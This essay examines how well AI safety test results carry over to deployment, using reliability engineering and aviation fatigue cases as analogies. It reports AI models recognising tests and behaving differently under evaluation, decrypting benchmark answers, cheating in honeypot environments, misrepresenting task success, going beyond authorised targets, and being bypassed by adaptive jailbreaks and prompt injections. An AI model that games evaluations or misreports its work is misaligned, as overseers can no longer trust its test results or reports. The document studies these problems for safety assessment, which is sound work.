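Sahoo and colleagues' experiment shows that a large enough change in the embeddings can ruin a classifier without an obvious warning. They didn't test a real update, and they list the size of real shifts as an open question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a typical update would do this. A developer can check by running a few thousand labelled comments through both versions of the model and comparing the classifier's mistakes. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update, which is sensible, though the retrained classifier also needs a test.

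### When updates reduce the failure rate

Old test results can also be too pessimistic if engineers have since found and fixed faults. The resulting fall in the failure rate over time is called reliability growth. Pan and colleagues looked for it in records of self-driving cars on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The records contain 479 disengagements, which are occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Most engineers would see these as a warning sign rather than a measure of crashes.

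Because a company that drives more will usually have more disengagements, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number in month t as

miles driven × e^(α + βt).

Here α sets the starting rate and β is the trend. If β is −0.072, the rate per mile falls by 7% each month, since e^(−0.072) = 0.93. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
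|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo drove by far the most, so it had the most disengagements despite having the lowest rate. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, but Waymo's apparent improvement depended on an assumption about chance.

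In a Poisson distribution, the simplest model for monthly counts, the variance equals the mean. If a company expects 9 disengagements a month, the count should typically vary by about √9 = 3. Waymo's counts had about twice the Poisson variance, perhaps because some months brought harder routes or a different mix of cars. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the trend's standard error by √2.03, or about 1.4, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated trend of −0.021 had been almost two standard errors from zero, which was already borderline. The correction reduced that distance to 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain the trend.

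Waymo may still have improved. A fall of 2.1% a month would cut the rate by about 40% over two years, but the data are too noisy to distinguish that from no change. Monthly counts of harmful replies from AI models are likely to have the same problem, because they can jump when a new jailbreak spreads and many people try it at once.

Even the clear trends don't prove that software updates made the cars more reliable. The companies may have chosen easier routes, or their safety drivers may have become less inclined to take over. A trend over two years also averages the effects of many changes, so it is weak evidence of whether the next update will help. GPT-4o, for example, had received several updates before the one that OpenAI had to withdraw.

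### How much old evidence can a developer reuse?

Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as a new one is safe but wasteful, because it discards everything the developer has learned about the old version. In practice, regulators often give some credit for a predecessor's record. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before, and American regulators have a simpler approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

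*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much credit a cautious assessor can justify. In its Bayesian method, the assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with test results. People rarely have enough evidence to state those beliefs in full, so the assessor gives only a few probabilities, and the method finds the worst result consistent with those probabilities.

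Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 request in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. There is then at least an 89% chance that both statements are true. In the worst case, the new version fails once in 1,000 requests with probability 89% and fails every time with probability 11%. Its expected failure rate before any testing is

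0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

One test without a failure rules out a version that fails every time. The worst case is then a version that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed the tests so far. The next table gives the worst-case expected failure rate for three levels of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Some entries come from the paper, and the others are calculated with its formula.

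| Clean tests of the new version | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For comparison, an assessor who knew nothing about the old version and considered every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n tests with no failures. That is about 8% after 10 tests, 0.1% after 1,000 and 0.01% after 10,000. Old evidence is therefore very useful when the developer can run only a few tests. In this example, it stops helping by about 1,000 tests, and after that the cautious method gives a worse result than ignoring the old evidence.

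The result never falls below 0.1% because the assessor claimed only that the old version fails *at most* once in 1,000 requests. In the worst case, both versions fail exactly that often, and no number of clean tests can completely rule this out. Littlewood and colleagues show that the limit disappears if the assessor gives the old version some chance of being perfect. With a 50% chance of perfection and 90% confidence in the new version, 10,000 clean tests bring the expected failure rate down to about 0.004%. Assuming a chance of perfection may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but it's hard to defend for a language model, which nearly always has some chance of producing a harmful reply.

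The paper also warns that using the old version's possible failure rates as the starting beliefs for the new one can be too optimistic, even though it may seem cautious to an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version is equally likely to fail once in 100 requests or once in 10,000. If the assessor starts with the same two possibilities for the new version, 1,000 clean tests practically rule out the higher rate and leave an expected rate of about 0.01%.

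Now suppose that if the old version fails once in 100 requests, the new one fails once in 1,000. The new version is never worse and may be ten times better, but the improvement makes a bad version harder to detect. A version that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the assessor can't rule it out. The expected failure rate after testing is about 0.036%, more than three times the rate the shortcut gives.

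### How sure can anyone be that an update is no worse?

The 90% in the example needs justification, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which an assessor had put a number on this belief. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious choice, since a fix is more likely to help than to do harm. The four pairs of models that Ford and colleagues compared are too few to set a figure for AI releases, but they don't support 90%.

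Some kinds of update can justify more confidence that earlier test evidence still holds. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only intervene to make things safe, every unsafe failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one. An AI developer could make this argument for a new classifier that can only block replies. The argument wouldn't hold if the developer also trained the model to refuse less, relying on the classifier to catch mistakes. It might also fail if blocking a reply is harmful, for instance when a person in crisis needs an answer.

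Test results for AI systems usually include some failures, but the calculation above assumes none. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the cautious method to tests with failures and calculates the worst-case chance of surviving a given number of future requests. It still assumes that failures are independent, and it cites earlier work showing that small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal.

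### Evidence from a harder test

Salako and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that stays the same while its environment changes. They focus particularly on the claim that a system is "stress-tested", meaning that it did well in a test harder than normal use. With their argument, a developer can use such a test without knowing an acceleration factor.

Divide the requests into types. If type i makes up a share tᵢ of all requests and fails with probability qᵢ, the overall failure rate is the sum of tᵢ × qᵢ. Suppose jailbreaks are 1% of requests in service but 50% in the test. If a jailbreak causes a failure once in 100 attempts and an ordinary request does so once in 10,000, the two rates are

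test: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00505

service: 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000199.

The system fails about 25 times as often in the test as in service. The developer doesn't know this ratio beforehand, because it depends on the failure probabilities that the test is supposed to measure. But as long as jailbreaks are at least as likely to cause failures as ordinary requests, the rate in service can't be higher than the rate in the test. If the system passes 3,000 such tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1% in the test, and therefore in service.

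The developer could have got the same bound from 3,000 ordinary requests. But the harder mix is more likely to expose a weakness, and if it doesn't, the developer can still draw a conclusion about normal use. A HALT test also looks for weaknesses, but it doesn't allow a conclusion about normal use.

The argument holds only if requests of each type are as difficult in the test as in service. If users discover a jailbreak that works 60% of the time, the failure rate in service rises to 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0061, which is higher than in the test. The developer also has to be right about which type is harder. If the model failed on 1 in 100 ordinary requests and 1 in 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the failure rate in service would be about twice the rate in the test. Ordinary requests could be the harder type if many of them were about recent events missing from the model's training data.

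Salako and colleagues recognize these risks and have the assessor state a probability that the argument holds. They also distinguish known weaknesses from suspected ones. If engineers choose the harder types only because similar systems have tended to fail on them, the inequality holds on average across such systems but may be false for this one.

### Testing the new version against the old

A regression test repeats the same checks after each change to catch anything that has stopped working. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies that build on hosted models run such tests themselves and reject any update that fails. The company writes down what the model must do, groups the tests by type of risk, and sets a threshold for each group. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time, and never write code with a known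 security flaw. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one group from offsetting a decline in another, such as GPT-5's greater vulnerability to attacks with images.

Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, but the next day it failed a check for safe encoding. They suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. Chance is at least as plausible, because they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another. A model that makes a mistake 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33).

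Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, addresses this problem by first measuring how much results vary when nothing has changed. Two groups of 30 questions cover whether a model seeks more resources or power than it needs and whether it accepts human control. Each question comes in six wordings. A third group contains 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classifies the answers.

Every model answers every question twice, and its two sets of answers should differ only by chance. Kaplan ran this check on 40 combinations of model and settings. For the questions about seeking resources, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 combinations, which is what chance alone would produce.

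Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. In representative comparisons, it was about 3 to 11 points for seeking resources and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. In one experiment, a model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, but the test couldn't distinguish that drop from chance. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing the detectable change from 15 points to 2 would take about 56 times as many questions, or nearly 2,000 harmful requests.

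To test whether the method detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The model can reason step by step before it answers. The table shows the percentage-point drop in its share of acceptable answers about seeking resources, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
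|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

Even the model trained on 75% harmful advice appeared unchanged with reasoning on, but the same weights gave far fewer acceptable answers with it off. A provider that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a decline that its earlier tests missed. Kaplan found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the effect, so disabling reasoning is probably riskier than shortening it.

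Kaplan created these changes by fine-tuning small models, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a typical provider's update. Results for the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest changes the test could otherwise detect. A company comparing two versions should run them on the same servers where it can, with reasoning on and off.

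If the test finds no change, Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change it could have missed. That figure would also help an assessor judge how confident to be that an update is no worse. For example, finding "no significant change" on 35 harmful requests is weak support for 90% confidence, since refusals could have fallen by 10 points without the test detecting it.

The comparison also requires answers from the old version, which a customer may lose access to on the day of the update. A company that depends on a hosted model should therefore save two full sets of answers before the update, one to compare with the new version's answers and the other to measure how much the old version's answers varied by chance.

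## What happens when models, developers and attackers react to the test?

Every method of extrapolation assumes that the thing tested will behave the same way in use, as a steel bar does in a test rig and in a bridge. This assumption can fail for AI. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, or its developer may train it on the test questions. Once the model is deployed, attackers can study its safeguards and choose whatever attack works best.

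### The car that recognised its test

Products other than AI have also behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

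The official test was easy to detect because it followed a fixed procedure. According to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used signals including steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed the fault, because even thousands of clean runs would not have measured the cars' emissions on the road. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September 2015. Later that month, the agency told manufacturers that it would add checks for such software and no longer rely only on the laboratory, according to *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) by the trade association NACS.

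A language model can start to notice tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which was deliberately designed to detect them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which signs of this awareness rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

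These scores partly reflect writing style. All the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

OpenAI's own traffic shows a sharper contrast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations from ChatGPT and from several kinds of test. A separate monitor checked how often the model's reasoning in those conversations dealt with grading or oversight.

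| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench, a private programming test | 99.5% | 17% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private set of questions | 98.9% | 0.8% |

The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

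Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations that it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises every test and mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate is 1% in the test and

0.054 × 1% + 0.946 × 10% ≈ 9.5%

in service. A larger test would only measure the 1% more precisely.

But both studies asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model *can* tell the difference. Unprompted, a model might never make the distinction, or might make it and behave the same way.

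### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

There is less evidence on behaviour, and it is mixed. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate that it had in 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the test results. Anthropic had earlier reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness was rising but had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

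*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small outside experiment, did measure an effect. It put Claude models in a honeypot, a test environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its low rates in honeypots may not carry over to other work.

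OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective moved the results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

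These results may be compatible, because the line in peralice's prompt also revealed what the benchmark measured. If a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is being measured, a model that guesses correctly may look safer than it is, and one that guesses wrong may look more dangerous. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will fail no more often in deployment than it did in the test.

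In a test that OpenAI based on a real incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Astra's score is hard to interpret because it reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, as *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, points out. The test can't rule out that Astra behaved well because of the grading, although it also stayed within bounds in the other runs. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

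Some testers have declined to draw conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that would not issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. For a similar reason, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Training towards the test

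A developer who knows the test questions can raise a model's score without improving the property the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model learns to refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a published test but still answers a fifth of the dangerous requests users send. It would score 100% on the test, although its refusal rate in real use is 80%.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that test answers spread to the web in papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model with a search tool may come across them by accident during the test. In some cases on BrowseComp, which measures how well models find obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers, so a correct answer was no longer evidence that the model could do the research.

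Choosing test questions that earlier models failed can make a newer model look safer than them even when it isn't. Suppose two equally safe models each answer 100 of 10,000 dangerous requests, independently and at random. If a tester keeps only the 100 requests that the older model answered, the older model will refuse 0% of them and the newer model about 99%.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for Astra favors newer models, because attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore warns that the older models' low scores don't represent real traffic. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which is a good check on whether Astra learned only to resist the attackers it trained against. But Astra still has the advantage of being newer than the models the prompts were written to defeat.

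Working towards a test can sometimes make a model safer. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in long-running agents and found that improving results on them led to safer behaviour in production. It could make that claim only because it also checked behaviour in production.

### Attackers choose the load

Unlike rain wearing away paint, an attacker looks for the weakest point and can keep using an attack once it works. A safeguard that stops 99 of 100 known attacks has a 1% failure rate on a fixed test that uses each attack once. But its failure rate could be 100% against an attacker who has found the one attack that works and uses only that.

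*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports bypassing 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) with attacks adapted to each defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites this as evidence that defences can appear robust against fixed attacks and still be vulnerable, and mentions another study that bypassed all eight defences it tested. The 2026 paper also compares a fixed attacker, which uses the same default page against every defence, with an adaptive one, which gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the system it is attacking.

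The number of attempts matters even if attackers learn nothing from them. On OpenAI's automated test of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%. That would still leave a 19% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better. OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attackers of the same general kind as those in the test, so other attackers may succeed more often.

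For its conversational jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports a more useful measure, under which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. A safety claim based on this measure can specify how many attempts it covers. Neither the forecasts by Jones and colleagues nor the decline measured in *JailbreaksOverTime* covers attackers who adapt.

### Held-back tests

The simplest protection against training on a test is to keep its questions secret. A developer can also measure the effect of such training by comparing scores on published and secret questions. If a model refuses 99% of 1,000 published requests and 90% of 1,000 secret ones of the same kind and difficulty, the nine-point gap is far larger than the two points or so that chance would explain, and 90% is the better estimate of how often the model refuses such requests.

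A secret test loses its value with use. A developer who revises a model until it does well on the secret questions has trained it towards them, even if they were never in the training data. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, because questions it has never seen can still look like test questions. GPT-5.2 identified the two private tests in the table as tests about 99% of the time.

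### Tests drawn from real traffic

Real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise as tests, and OpenAI's deployment simulation reuses them. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. After the release, the researchers graded real replies in the same way and compared the rates with the forecast.

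GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, did so for 7.

The forecasts did less well when compared with simply assuming no change, which is also hard to beat when forecasting accuracy. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It helped most when something did change, and was closer in 8 of those 11 cases. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after the model's release.

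The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers found that the main cause was a difference between the simulated and real environments, rather than changes in what users asked. Without this difference, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

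Agents make such differences more likely because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had a model simulate these tools' responses. When that model had a copy of the original code, past tool responses and other aids, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

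Even a perfect copy of last month's traffic doesn't include next year's requests, and it will usually miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing one. The method tests only a single reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over a whole conversation.

Developers keep their traffic private, which further limits outsiders. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is better than one might expect from such old conversations, but OpenAI notes that people who volunteered their chats may have left out sensitive uses, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

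### Comparing the test with service

The EPA responded to Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring cars on the road, and an AI developer can likewise measure how its models behave after deployment. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. If a test of the same agents on similar work found a rate of 0.1%, the developer would know that the test was missing something.

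Comparing test results with behaviour in service is harder for a model than for a car. A sensor can measure nitrogen oxides on any drive, and emissions at 40 times the limit show up quickly. Misbehaviour by a model may be rare, and another model usually has to judge whether it occurred. The situations in the test and in service also have to be comparable. If users mostly ask for easy, harmless work, a lower failure rate in service doesn't mean the test was too harsh.

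Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use a test to compare its behaviour in tests and with real users. Kaplan describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that the adjustment can work, because they knew what the hidden behaviour was. Nobody knows in advance what hidden behaviour a commercial model might have, and outside testers rarely have access to its internal activity.

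Comparing test results with behavior in deployment works least well for the most serious failures. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that checking whether any measure of a test's realism works requires data from deployment. A developer can collect that data for failures such as misleading progress reports, but it can't responsibly give an unproven agent a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it behaves as well as it did in the test.

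## Should a model have a fixed life or be kept in service by inspection?

When no test can show how long a model will stay safe, its operator still has to decide how often to check it and when to withdraw it. Aircraft engineers have two main approaches to a similar problem. In safe-life design, they predict how long a part will last, divide by a safety factor, and retire the part at that age even if it looks sound. In damage-tolerant design, they assume the part already contains a flaw and inspect it often enough to find the flaw before it becomes dangerous. Engineers began with safe life and added damage tolerance after a series of crashes, some involving designs that had passed long fatigue tests.

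### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first pressurized jet airliner, and its makers planned for a life of 10,000 flights. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how they tested it. They first pressurized a prototype fuselage about 30 times to between normal flight pressure and twice that, then another 2,000 times to slightly above normal. In 1953 they used the same fuselage for a fatigue test, and it survived 16,000 cycles at normal pressure before it cracked at the corner of a window.

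On 10 January 1954, a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurized flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified everything its engineers thought might have caused the crash, but they didn't consider fatigue of the fuselage. Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April, another broke up near Naples after only 900 flights, killing 21 people.

The earlier pressure test had made the fatigue test misleading. The high pressure had permanently changed the metal around the prototype's window corners, where stress was highest, and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never been exposed to that pressure. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a cabin not already used for strength tests.

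*Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) describes a similar effect in the KC-135, an American tanker aircraft. In a 1962 fatigue test, engineers loaded the wing to 90% of its design limit every 200 flights and found 367 cracks. In 1972 they reduced these peaks to 62% and found 1,060 cracks, because an occasional heavy load slows the growth of existing cracks. A test harsher than service can therefore make a product look more durable than it is.

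An AI developer could repeat the Comet mistake by testing a model with step-by-step reasoning on and then serving it with reasoning off. The test result would be accurate for the system tested, but that system would be stronger than the one in service. In Kaplan's experiments, turning reasoning off exposed large declines.

### The F-111

After fatigue destroyed several of its B-47 bombers in 1958, the US Air Force set out to determine the safe life of its aircraft by testing. Engineers loaded an airframe repeatedly and divided the hours it survived by a "scatter factor", usually four, to allow for differences between aircraft. A fighter designed to fly for 4,000 hours therefore had to last 16,000 hours in the test.

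The F-111 fighter-bomber reached 16,000 simulated hours in testing. The Air Force credited it with a safe life of 6,000 hours because the test loads were harsher than those expected in service. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 lost a wing during a training flight in Nevada, and both pilots died, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) puts the aircraft's flight time at 105 hours.

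The wing broke at a steel fitting that had been cracked since it was made. The factory had inspected such parts with magnetic particles, ultrasound and X-rays, but the crack's position and angle kept all three methods from detecting it.

A bigger safety factor would probably not have prevented the crash. Lincoln notes that lifetimes vary more for high-strength steel than for aluminium, so the factor may need to be as high as 13. The Air Force had in effect counted the test as 24,000 hours of normal flying, and dividing that by 13 still gives a safe life of about 1,850 hours. The factor allows for ordinary variation between parts, but the part that failed had a serious defect that the tested one lacked.

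The Air Force tested each of the other F-111s before returning it to service. Engineers cooled the aircraft to −40 °C and loaded it to its design limits. Steel is more brittle when cold, so a smaller crack is enough to break it. If the aircraft survived, the engineers knew the largest crack it could still contain and could calculate how many hours of normal flight it would take for that crack to become dangerous. They repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Lincoln counts 11 major failures in these tests and concludes that each of those aircraft would otherwise have failed in service before the end of its supposed safe life.

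An ideal safety test for AI would work the same way: each pass would guarantee a known period of safe service. The Air Force could calculate that period because it knew how fast cracks grow in steel, but nobody has a similar law for the time between a model's last successful test and its first serious failure.

### Assume that the flaw exists

Damage tolerance still relies on extrapolation, but only from one inspection to the next. Engineers assume that a crack exists in a critical place and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. For its newer aircraft, the US Air Force assumes an initial crack of 1.27 mm and requires the structure to withstand the crack's growth for two design lifetimes.

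Suppose a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from a size that inspectors can find to one that breaks the part. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives them two chances to catch it. The Air Force bases its inspections on a crack size that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. If each inspection misses one crack in ten and the misses are independent, both inspections miss one crack in a hundred. But if the inspection method can't detect a crack, as in the F-111, repeating the inspection doesn't help.

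The Air Force adopted damage tolerance in standards issued in 1972 and 1974. In 1978, the FAA required inspections based on damage tolerance for new large airliners, but engineers could still use a safe life where such inspections were impractical.

### Many small cracks

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a 19-year-old Boeing 737, lost a large part of its upper fuselage over Hawaii. The sudden loss of pressure swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed safely. *89,680 Cycles* (Tim, 2026) reports that the aircraft had been through about 89,680 pressurization cycles, nearly twice as many as a comparable aircraft on the mainland.

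This aircraft was already in a special inspection programme for aging airliners. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains that the programme didn't include a specific search for fatigue cracks forming in many places at once. Engineers had expected that if several cracks joined up, a flap of skin would open and release the pressure safely, making the damage obvious. Instead, many small cracks grew unnoticed along a joint, then quickly linked up and tore the fuselage open.

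The airline was also at fault. The NTSB's accident summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. An inspection schedule is therefore useful only if it covers the right kind of damage and people carry it out properly.

Several AI safeguards can also weaken at once. Suppose a harmful reply has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which misses 1% of cases. All three miss one case in a million. If each miss rate rises to 3%, all three miss 27 cases in a million. An operator who repairs a safeguard only when its own miss rate passes 5% would repair none of them, even though harmful replies now get through 27 times as often.

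### Where the evidence ends

The FAA's final rule *Aging Airplane Program* (November 2010) required manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for certain airliners. This limit is the number of flights, flight hours or both up to which they have shown that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely, given the design and any required maintenance. An airline may not operate the aircraft beyond this limit unless the FAA approves an extension.

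To decide when to replace or strengthen a vulnerable part, engineers first estimate when half the fleet would develop widespread damage if nobody intervened. In the FAA's example, they divide that figure by two if inspections can find the cracks, or by three if not. If the estimate is 90,000 flights, they must replace or strengthen the part by 45,000 flights in the first case and 30,000 in the second. The limit of validity can be later than that, provided that airlines do this work on time.

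Unlike a safe life, the limit of validity marks the point at which the evidence runs out, and the aircraft may well be sound beyond it. A manufacturer can extend the limit with further tests and analysis, and with findings from old aircraft taken apart to look for cracks. Tiffany and colleagues discuss the difficulties of developing and validating such limits.

### A retirement age for models?

To set a safe life for a model, a developer would need to know when many similar models became unsafe in service, and how much those times varied. No record of this exists. Hosted models typically stay in service for 12 to 30 months, but developers retire them mainly for commercial reasons.

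A fixed life would also offer little protection against an undiscovered jailbreak. Like the crack in the F-111, the weakness is there from the first day, so the model could fail after a week or three years, depending on when somebody finds the attack.

Retiring a model can increase the risk if its replacement is less safe, as two of the four newer models in Ford and colleagues' comparison appeared to be. Replacing a model also doesn't remove a weakness that its successor shares. When the Air Force replaced the lower wing surfaces of 29 KC-135s, it had to use the same brittle alloy because no other design was available. Lincoln thinks the new surfaces probably still improved safety because they hadn't accumulated years of damage, but a new model with the same vulnerability to a jailbreak wouldn't have that advantage.

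Fixed lives make more sense for conversations and stored memories, which an operator can reset without replacing the model. A limit of validity suits the model itself better, because the developer would only have to state which uses and what period the evidence covers, not predict when the model will become unsafe.

### How often to inspect

The jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* provides figures for a simple inspection schedule. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, or about 274 days. Suppose the operator can tolerate a miss rate of 1%. If the rate rises in a straight line, it grows by 5.3/274 = 0.0193 percentage points a day and reaches the limit after

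(1 − 0.2)/0.0193 ≈ 41 days.

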